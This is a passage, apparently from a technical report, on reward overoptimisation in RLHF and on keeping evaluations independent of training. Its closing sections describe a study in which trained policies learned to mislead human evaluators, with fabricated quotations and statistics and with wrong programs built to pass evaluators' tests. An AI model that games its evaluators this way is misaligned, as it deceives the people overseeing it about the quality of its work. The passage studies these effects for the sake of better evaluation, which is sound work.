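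The usual training statistics don't show when to stop. Among models of the same size, win rates were poorly predicted by both the loss and the share of comparisons that the policy's implied scores ranked correctly. A falling probability for the preferred texts is not a reliable sign either, since it accompanied both improvement and decline. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the fall. A developer who uses DPO should therefore save several versions of the model during the first pass and have people or a separate judge model compare the texts those versions generate.

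### Ensembles of reward models

If a policy exploits the mistakes of one reward model, using a group of reward models might correct for them. One option is to average their scores. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score in the group, and the other lowers the score when the models disagree.

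Suppose three reward models score one answer 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, and another 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Averaging favours the first answer, 1.1 to 1.0. The cautious rule compares the lowest scores, −0.5 and 0.9, so it favours the second, on which the models agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises the evidence that such rules can substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy.

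Ensembles help only where their models disagree. If all three had given the first answer 2.0, no rule for combining the scores would have exposed the error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models but did not eliminate reward hacking, because some errors were common to every member. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when they differed only in their later training on human judgments, but even separately pretrained models shared errors. Some of these errors may come from the judgments themselves, and training more models on the same judgments can't correct those.

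Ensembles also take more compute, because every member has to score every text. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including several output layers on one shared network, small add-on modules called LoRA adapters, and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. In one comparison it cites, ensembles of adapters were less prone to reward hacking than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. This fits with Eisenstein and colleagues' result, since models with more in common probably share more mistakes. leogao guessed that a simple ensemble of ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would do a lot worse than one model with 100 million, though he had run few such experiments.

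### How far a stock of comparisons can go

More comparisons should allow stronger optimisation, but the 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how much stronger. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve average quality by more than

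σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. A policy that stays within K nats can't concentrate enough on the best answers to gain more than σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. The policy can at best choose the best relevant answer among those compared, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows.

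If p is 1%, for example, 60,000 comparisons give a data limit of 7.1 nats, and doubling the comparisons raises it to only 7.8. Divergence beyond the limit brings no gain, but in the model it also does no harm, because the proof uses a proxy that equals the expected quality given the data. Such a proxy avoids extreme scores for answers with little evidence. Real reward models can give these answers extreme scores that are wrong, which is why real curves fall instead of levelling off.

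The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80% for √M. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but there is firmer support for the conclusion that returns diminish steeply as M grows.

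The rule doesn't give a budget that can be used as it stands, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. The experiments also used no human judgments and trained no policy, covering best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Real reinforcement learning uses more divergence for the same gain, so a limit in nats from this model would not apply to it directly.

### Choosing a stopping point

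The easiest way to look for a turning point is best-of-n, which requires no policy training. A developer can use one pool of candidates to find the reward model's pick for n = 4, 16 and 64, then have people compare these picks with ordinary texts from the reference model. If the win rate has stopped rising by n = 16, the reward model needs better or more judgments before anyone trains against it. A softer version of best-of-n favours high-scoring candidates without always taking the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives bounds which suggest that an intermediate selection strength is best when the reward model is an imperfect proxy.

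True quality can improve again after it first drops. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out the conditions under which it rises and then falls as n grows, and those under which it falls and then rises. Testing several values of n can distinguish these cases better than stopping at the first decline.

For reinforcement learning, the developer can save versions of the policy at increasing distances from the reference model and collect judgments on each. Fitting the scaling law to only two early versions gives an unreliable estimate of the peak. Suppose people prefer the policy to the reference model 67.3% of the time at 4 nats and 69.9% of the time at 9 nats. Converting each win rate w into a score log(w/(1 − w)) and solving for the coefficients puts the peak at about 20 nats. But with 780 comparisons for each version, lowering the second win rate by one standard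 error moves the estimate to about 9 nats, and raising it by one standard error moves the estimate to well over 100. The formula is useful for drawing a curve through many measurements, but it can't replace measurements beyond the suspected peak.

The peak is usually flat. With the illustrative coefficients for reinforcement learning, every version with a divergence between 9 and 36 nats scores within about 6% of the best. If the scores behave like those of a Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the best version to the one at 9 nats only 51.4% of the time, and confirming the difference would take about 10,000 comparisons. A sensible choice is therefore the version with the smallest divergence that raters can't distinguish from the best. Its reported win rate should come from judgments that weren't used to choose it, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends held-out human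 judgments for the final system.

A company with many training runs may want to automate the decision of when to stop each one. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a program that halts a run when its scores on separate evaluations decline. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimising, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught only about half as many overoptimising runs, and stopping every run at a fixed point halted far too many healthy ones. The program has not yet been shown to work on real training runs, and it can only be as reliable as the evaluations it uses.

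Some developers don't yet know which qualities they will want. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) argues from economic theory that they should often keep preferences out of training and apply them afterwards, because training for one objective can discard information needed for another. The argument assumes that users can apply their preferences well, and the paper's main results concern predictions of yes-or-no outcomes. For generated text, best-of-n is a practical way to follow this advice.

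Stopping at the best average may still be wrong if some errors are much worse than others. In the earlier table, true value is close to its peak at β = 0.7, where 6% of answers are misleading. If each misleading answer had a true value of −5 instead of −1, the best β would be about 1.3, and the policy at β = 0.7 would be slightly worse than the model before training. Raters who only choose the better of two answers don't say how bad a misleading answer is, so the developer has to decide that and count misleading answers separately at each version.

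## Keeping a measure that training has not used

A developer who compares saved versions of a policy and releases the best one will want to publish its win rate. The win rate from the comparisons used to choose that version is too high, even if nobody trained on them, because the version won partly by luck.

### Picking the best of ten

Suppose ten versions of a policy are as good as the reference model, so each has a true win rate of 50%. Raters compare each version with the reference model 200 times. The standard error of each measured win rate is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring version will therefore have a measured win rate of about 55% on average. If the developer then collects 200 fresh judgments on that version, its expected win rate is 50%.

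A significance test doesn't solve the problem. Each version has a small chance of looking significantly better than the reference model by luck, and with ten versions, at least one will do so more than a fifth of the time. The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, from 2 points for two versions to about 9 for a hundred. Collecting four times as many judgments per version would halve it. It is also smaller when raters see every version on the same prompts, because an unusually easy set of prompts then raises all the scores and doesn't affect which version wins.

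Selection is still worthwhile when the versions differ. If their true win rates also vary by about 3.5 points around 50%, the best measured rate will average 57.7%, while that version's true rate will average 53.8%. The developer would then report a gain of nearly eight points when the true gain is nearly four. Testing the winner alone on 200 fresh comparisons, in addition to the original 2,000, corrects the report.

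### Choosing with some scores and evaluating with others

A developer who can't afford new judgments could choose the winner with half of the existing ones and evaluate it with the other half. But the choice would be less reliable, and half of the judgments on the losing versions would go unused. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) study a method that rotates the roles, so that every score helps to choose in some rounds and to evaluate in others. They developed it for best-of-n with a judge whose score for the same answer varies between attempts.

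Suppose that a judge scores three answers three times each.

| Answer | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7.33 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.67 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 |

If the program used all three columns to choose, it would pick A and report 7.33. Holdout instead chooses with two columns and evaluates the choice with the third. With columns 1 and 2 it chooses A, which scores 7 in column 3. With columns 2 and 3 it chooses B, which scores 6 in column 1. With columns 1 and 3 it chooses A again, which scores 6 in column 2. The average of these three scores is 6.33. The estimate from a single table can be too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero over many tables because each choice is evaluated with a column that was not used to make it.

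The 6.33 is an estimate for a procedure that chooses with two scores per answer, although the table holds three. Shah and Li prove that an estimate can be right on average for every possible judge only if the procedure chooses with fewer scores per answer than the table holds.

The reason is easiest to see with one yes-or-no score for each of two answers. Let a and b be the probabilities that the judge approves of answers A and B. The program picks the approved answer and tosses a coin if there is a tie, so it picks A with probability ½ + (a − b)/2. The average approval rate of the chosen answer is then

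(a + b)/2 + (a − b)²/2

This expression contains a², but the expected value of anything calculated from one yes-or-no score per answer can contain a only to the first power. No such calculation can therefore match the expression for all values of a and b. In general, choosing with J scores produces powers up to J + 1, and a table with K scores per answer can match only powers up to K.

Making the estimate right on average increases its variance. Shah and Li consider scores with normally distributed noise of variance σ² and choose the winner with all but one of the K columns. In the worst case, the mean squared error of the best unbiased estimate shrinks in proportion to σ²/√K, whereas a biased estimate can achieve σ²/K. Going from 16 to 64 scores per answer would therefore roughly halve the error of the unbiased estimate and quarter that of the biased one. In a simulation with eight answers,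 16 scores each and two answers tied for best, Holdout had a mean squared error of 0.118, compared with 0.063 for reporting the winner's average. However, Holdout did better when the program chose among four answers drawn from a pool of eight equally good ones (0.045 against 0.080). The extra error also becomes much smaller if the developer keeps J fixed as K grows, because several columns are then left for evaluation.

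A developer who can obtain one more score for the winning answer doesn't need the rotation. The new score is an unbiased estimate for a procedure that chooses with all K columns. A single score is noisy, so the developer would average such scores over many prompts.

The same rotation works for versions of a policy. A developer could divide the 200 judgments on each of the ten versions into four batches of 50, with different raters and prompts in each batch, then choose a version with three batches and evaluate it with the fourth. This would estimate the average quality of the versions that the procedure selects, so a developer who wants an estimate for one particular version should still buy fresh judgments on it.

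The guarantee requires the scores for an answer to be independent of each other. In a simulation where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, Holdout overestimated quality by 0.04 when an answer's scores had a correlation of 0.1, and by 0.14 when the correlation was 0.4. Repeated scores from one judge model could easily be correlated, because a model that overrates an answer for its confident tone will probably do so every time. Shah and Li tested only synthetic scores, so it is unknown how close real judges' scores come to being independent.

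### Separate data

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge model's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The same description fits scores from reward models and people. New judgments from the same source remove the inflation caused by noise but repeat the bias, which training can increase. To detect this bias, a developer needs a check whose biases differ from those of the training score. The check can use different data, different raters or a different metric.

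In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic split a set of comparisons between chatbot answers into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies to score well on one reward model and used the other only for evaluation. The two models' scores agreed closely at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the reward model used in training giving the higher score. In an experiment with seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the scores diverged less when the reward models were larger.

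This split exposes errors that come from one half of the data. If the better answers in the training half happened to open with a greeting more often, only the training reward model would learn to reward greetings. A policy that opened every answer with a greeting would then score higher under that model but not under the reward model trained on the other half.

Splitting the data can't reveal a preference that runs through both halves. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and a reward model trained on either half could learn to favor such links. The researchers call the experiment inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same way. The models' sources of data also overlapped heavily. At one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of the comparisons, and nearly all the answers came from models of one size.

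The researchers consider it more rigorous to have people compare versions of the policy saved during training. When they did this, people's preferences showed large improvements but didn't match the reward models' predictions. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's answers having moved away from those in the reward model's training data. A test reward model trained on the same data has the same weakness, so agreement between the two scores is a reason to continue training but a poor basis for a published win rate.

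Developers should also keep all comparisons on one prompt in the same half, because they can be closely related. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data because the same answers kept recurring. If the 36 comparisons were split between the training and test halves, the test reward model would learn from many of the same answers, and the same person's opinion of them, as the training reward model.

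### Separate raters

The InstructGPT researchers also tested whether their policies had learned the tastes of the particular people who produced the training data. These were about 40 contractors, who also did the main evaluations. The researchers had selected them with a test of how well they noticed harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. They then hired more raters from the same vendors. These held-out raters didn't take the test and produced no training data, but they also greatly preferred the InstructGPT models to the original GPT-3 models.

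In a related experiment, the researchers divided the training raters into five groups. They left out each group in turn, trained a reward model on the judgments of the other four, and tested it on the group left out. The reward models predicted left-out raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose judgments they had learned from. Guessing would give 50%, so about seven-eighths of the reward models' advantage over guessing carried over to new people. The rest may have come from the habits of individual raters.

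Using held-out raters catches a policy that has learned to please a few people, but it would catch much less if the new raters missed the same errors as the training raters. The held-out raters came from the same vendors and agreed with each other somewhat more often (77.3%) than the training raters did (72.6%), though this, like any agreement figure, could reflect shared errors. For OpenAI's copying summarisers, a second group of crowdworkers might well have done what the first did and checked for copying instead of checking facts.

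New raters can't tell whether an answer served the person who asked, either. The InstructGPT paper points out that its raters hadn't written the prompts and might misread what the customers wanted. The researchers did at least take test prompts only from customers whose prompts they hadn't used in training, so the policies couldn't do well merely by learning those customers' habits.

The researchers also changed the instructions. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about these. This makes the evaluation more useful to someone worried about false answers, but it makes a disappointing result harder to interpret, since the cause could be the policy or the new standard. A developer who can afford it should also have some final texts judged under the old instructions.

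### Separate metrics

Automatic metrics seem to offer an easier way to keep a measure independent of training, because a developer can optimise one metric and report another. Researchers in machine translation have tested this idea more thoroughly than those in most other fields. They have many neural metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, which resemble reward models because they are trained to predict people's ratings of translations.

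Translation systems often use a metric to choose their output through *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding*. The system writes n candidate translations of a sentence. The metric then scores each candidate n times, with each of the n candidates in turn serving as the reference, and the system returns the candidate with the highest average:

choose the yᵢ that maximises (1/n) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here u(yᵢ, yⱼ) is the metric's score for candidate yᵢ when yⱼ is the reference. If two of three candidates say that a parcel will ship this afternoon and the third says it is out of stock, the third usually won't be chosen because it resembles neither of the others. The method assumes that a translation close to many plausible ones is probably good. It takes a lot of computation, since 128 candidates require 16,384 scores for each sentence. Quality estimation (QE) decoding takes less, and is best-of-n with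 a metric that needs no reference. The usual baseline is *greedy decoding*, in which the model writes a single translation by always taking the most probable next token.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term *metric interference* for evaluating a system with the metric that shaped it or a related one. They applied MBR decoding with several metrics to 20 candidates per sentence from a translation model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives some of their English-to-Chinese results. BLEURT is another neural metric, and chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

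| How the system chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

COMET and BLEURT each give higher scores to the translations chosen with that same metric. Choosing translations with one metric slightly lowered their scores on the other. A developer who saw only the COMET column would report a clear improvement, but the table doesn't show whether people would agree.

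Interference was weaker when a metric only selected training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection. But nearly all the metrics, including those based on word overlap, rated the three models trained on metric-selected data above the one trained on random data. The improvement was therefore probably real, although it was impossible to tell from the scores which metric had made the best selection.

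The disagreement between COMET and BLEURT in the table was unusual. For the study's other three language pairs, all the neural metrics agreed on whether MBR decoding had helped. This agreement may reflect a shared bias rather than independent confirmation, because the metrics have similar architectures and were trained on similar data. Pombal and colleagues found that, for individual sentences, choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less than choosing with COMET did.

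In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 candidate translations per sentence with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. None of the eight metrics they tested individually gave a general improvement over greedy decoding. Six other neural metrics scored the translations chosen by MetricX-QE, a version of MetricX that needs no reference, higher than the greedy ones, but the raters found them worse.

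Two metrics can make the same mistake. In one Chinese text about an online order, the seller replies that the parcel hasn't been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX chose a fluent English sentence saying that the seller doesn't have the item in stock. XCOMET-XXL, a metric from a different family, chose the same sentence, so evaluating the MetricX system with XCOMET-XXL would not have revealed the error. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics reward fluency at the expense of accuracy. With MBR decoding in particular, a candidate with an invented detail can be chosen because many other candidates contain the same detail.

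Earlier studies had found that people did prefer MBR decoding with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the result changed because older systems wrote clumsily, so choosing the more fluent candidate was a real improvement, whereas newer systems are already fluent and have less to gain. Their own evidence is limited, since only one person judged each translation and all the candidates came from one model. Whichever result is typical, the other metrics can't replace a human evaluation if their scores rise whether or not people see an improvement.

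Combining metrics improved the choice of translation. For each metric, the researchers ranked the 128 candidates from best to worst, then picked the candidate with the best average rank. Raters judged the translations from the best such ensemble to be significantly better than those from greedy decoding. In the parcel example, COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL gave the false sentence lower scores, which was enough for the ensemble to reject it. However, a metric used in the ensemble can no longer serve as a separate check.

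Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated metric instead. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict the metric's score from the scores of other metrics, using translations from systems that the metric has not influenced. For a system that the metric did influence, the prediction replaces the actual score. On data from a 2024 translation competition, the corrected scores matched human rankings better than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The correction needs no new human judgments, but it can't remove a bias that all the other metrics share.

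### Judge models as both reward and evaluator

The same problem arises when a judge model supplies the reward during training and then grades the result. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a judge model with 7 billion parameters, to choose translations from Chinese to English. The average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

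*Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash both supplied the training signal and measured the result. On 81 test prompts, the model's average rubric score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 after. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers to the same prompts, the trained model again scored 0.795, but the original model scored 0.772, so the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 under Gemini's grading, and from 25 to 26 under GPT's. The paper acknowledges that the answers changed as well as the judge, and 81 prompts is a small sample, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that Gemini overrated the model trained on its scores.

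*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives clearer evidence, because it compares two judges' scores throughout training. The researchers trained smaller judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on preference labels from a strong judge model, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. When the smaller judge did not reason before giving its verdict, the policy's score from that judge kept rising while its score from the strong judge began to fall.

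Two judges rarely use the scale in the same way, so a gap between their scores doesn't by itself indicate a problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore tracks how the gap changes. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to prompts unlike those used in training. A judge that always scores 0.1 too high doesn't affect the trend in the gap. If the gap widens, the policy is learning something that only the training judge rewards. The paper also records the share of rubric criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects, which can help a developer choose which answers to read.

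A widening gap between the two judges' scores is stronger evidence of a problem than a steady gap is of there being none. If both judges prefer longer answers and the policy's answers keep getting longer, both judges' biases will grow with length and their scores will rise together.

Using several judges for the check makes a shared bias less likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation only, and takes their unanimous verdict on each criterion. Each model agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders agree with each other. The panel uses the same rubrics as the training judge in order to isolate that judge's errors, which was the purpose of the study, but a fault in the rubric therefore affects both scores.

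A developer may also be tempted to train with the best judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed its test scores. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. They got better results by giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed. One of the two tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, so the gain on that test doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so a developer who trains with every good judge has only people left to evaluate the result.

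Judge models are most useful during a training run, when they can grade a new version every few minutes. The evaluating judge should come from a different family than both the training judge and the policy, because judge models tend to favour text from their own family. Before relying on it, the developer should compare its judgments with people's on texts from the trained policy. Agreement on the reference model's texts isn't enough, because agreement can fall after optimisation, as ROUGE's agreement with people did on optimised summaries.

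### Dividing 20,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can pay for 20,000 human comparisons and wants a reward model, a trained policy and a win rate to publish. The developer can't collect all the comparisons in advance, because choosing and evaluating policies requires text from policies that don't exist yet. One reasonable way to divide the comparisons follows.

| Purpose | Comparisons | What raters compare |
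|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model | 13,000 | Answers from the reference model, and later from early policies |
| Selecting a reward model | 1,800 | The same kinds of answers, on other prompts |
| Selecting one of ten policies | 3,000 | Each policy with the reference model |
| Final evaluation | 2,200 | The selected policy with the reference model, on new prompts |

Developers will find it easiest to start with the final evaluation, because its size depends on the precision they need, not on the total budget. With 2,200 comparisons, each on a different prompt, they have an 80% chance of finding that a true win rate of 53% is significantly better than 50%. They should set the prompts aside before training begins and use raters who have judged nothing else in the project.

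If a developer uses 3,000 comparisons to choose among ten versions of a policy, each version gets 300, and its measured win rate has a standard error of 2.9 points. If one version is truly three points better than the other nine, which are equal, the developer will pick it only about 35% of the time, though a wrong choice lowers the win rate by just three points. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise the chance of picking the best version to about 50%, which improves the expected win rate by less than half a point. The developer can also improve the selection without adding comparisons, by using 150 on each version and then another 300 on each of the best five.

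The developer can also use these 3,000 comparisons to test whether a judge model's verdicts still match people's as training proceeds, because the comparisons cover texts at ten different distances from the reference model. The final evaluation uses other judgments, so this test doesn't affect it.

The developer can use the remaining 1,800 comparisons for selection to measure how often each candidate reward model agrees with people. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 1.1 points. The developer can choose the reward model's size and training settings based on these results, but the chosen model's measured accuracy will then be slightly inflated, for the same reason that the win rate of the best of ten policies is.

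This leaves 13,000 of the developer's 20,000 comparisons for training, which probably does little harm. Under Aouad and colleagues' tentative rule, if 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt, the smaller training set lowers the limit on the achievable gain by less than 4%.

Suppose the selected policy wins 58% of its comparisons during selection and 55% in the final evaluation. The developer should publish the 55%, with an interval of about 53% to 57%. Luck alone could explain the three-point drop, since the best of ten equally good versions would look 4.4 points too good at 300 comparisons each. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the policy got worse or that the new raters were harsher.

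If an expert check costs five times as much as a comparison, a developer who is worried about false statements could replace 500 of the final comparisons with 100 expert checks. The margin of error on the win rate would grow only from 2.1 to 2.4 points. A hundred checks can't measure precisely how often a rare error occurs, but they would probably reveal an error that occurs in a tenth of the answers.

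These proportions don't suit a developer with far fewer comparisons. Out of 2,000, a final evaluation would need about 780 just to detect a true win rate of 55%. That would leave 1,220 for training the reward model, and the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments needed more than that to do much better than chance. The developer would do better to use the comparisons to choose between existing models and evaluate the winner.

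The final evaluation stays separate from training only as long as the developer doesn't act on it. If a disappointing result leads to more training and another evaluation, the earlier evaluation becomes part of selection. Reporting the best of ten such attempts, each with 2,200 comparisons, would add about 1.6 points to the reported win rate of a policy that never improved. The developer can avoid this by publishing every result, or by treating the old comparisons as training data and paying for a new final set.

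## When training teaches a model to persuade its judges

New prompts, new raters and judgments not used in training protect a final evaluation only if people can recognise a better answer. Where they can't, training on their judgments can teach a policy to give wrong answers that people accept. New raters will tend to accept those answers too, so the evaluation will show an improvement even though the answers haven't improved.

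### Misleading the reward model and misleading people

Reward models make some errors that human raters do not. A policy trained on Stiennon and colleagues' small reward model could have scored well by ending every summary with a pointless "What should I do?", but a fresh rater would soon have noticed the problem, and the developer would have seen high reward-model scores alongside a disappointing win rate.

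A reward model can also predict people's judgments correctly when those judgments are wrong. Suppose raters accept invented statistics because they have no time to check them. A policy that learns to invent statistics will then raise both its proxy score and its win rate, so comparing the two does not reveal the problem. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours high-scoring text whatever the reason for the score.

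Let a be the share of a policy's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = a t + (1 − a) f

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. Overall approval is then 60%. If training raises approval of incorrect answers to 65% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 72.5%. Hiring more raters would make the 72.5% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of the three percentages had changed. To find that out, the evaluator has to know which answers are correct.

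### An experiment with known answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks where they knew whether an answer was correct. In the question-answering task, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's unit tests (automatic checks of what a program does, 34 per problem on average).

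The researchers used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters each. For question answering, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and a general one trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they based the reward on how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between actual correctness and the verdicts.

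People then judged 250 outputs from each policy before and after this training, without knowing which was which. For question answering, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each output was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

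| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

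Together, the approval and error columns show how many of the new approvals went to wrong outputs. Approving one more wrong output raises both figures, while approving one more correct output raises approval and lowers the error rate. So if the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the increase in wrongly approved outputs is half the sum of the changes in approval and error. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or 14.35 points, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. With the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points as a share of all answers, and approved correct ones fell by about 5.

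The six-point rise in approval could be chance, since the standard error of such a difference is over four points. The increases of 18 to 24 points in the last column are less likely to be chance. They cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per comparison, which gives a standard error of about seven points. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained policy's outputs, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly more time on the trained policy's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

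### How the wrong outputs passed

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the model defended the same answer throughout an argument and supported it with plausible quotations and figures. One evaluator approved a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up. Other arguments quoted the passage selectively or hid a faulty causal step, so even an evaluator who checked the quotations could be misled. People's trust in an assertive tone probably helped, but much of the persuasion came from the content.

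The trained policy's programs passed the tests evaluators wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's version passed 58.3% of the problem's full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first one. The trained policy's version passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators tested them instead of reading them. They also contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

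### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, which was given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness went up, while evaluators' approval rose slightly or fell. Their acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less than under the original rewards.

So reinforcement learning makes errors persuasive only when the reward favors errors that people miss. The programming result is the best evidence for this, because both rewards came from running tests and differed only in how many tests they used. For question answering, the true reward didn't depend on the argument, and the arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often answered "not sure". The question-answering comparison therefore can't separate the effect of rewarding arguments wrongly from the effect of rewarding them at all.

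### A disputed setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found two serious problems in the question-answering experiment. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score only how good an argument sounded. The policy was given just the first few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these shortened passages as insufficient to answer the question. Because the policy usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the policy had little to learn except persuasion. When the critics reran the training, the resulting policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

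They then fixed the experiment that used the general reward model by switching to the newer Llama 3.1, letting it reason before answering, and giving the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the proxy score also rose. When they again shortened the passage for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and nobody else appears to have done so.

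In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team argues that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second argument has some merit, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed and the evaluators had three. But the original paper never mentions these choices and presents its setup as standard practice, so a reader would have taken its results as typical. The results are better read as showing what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the truth.

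The programming result has held up better. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

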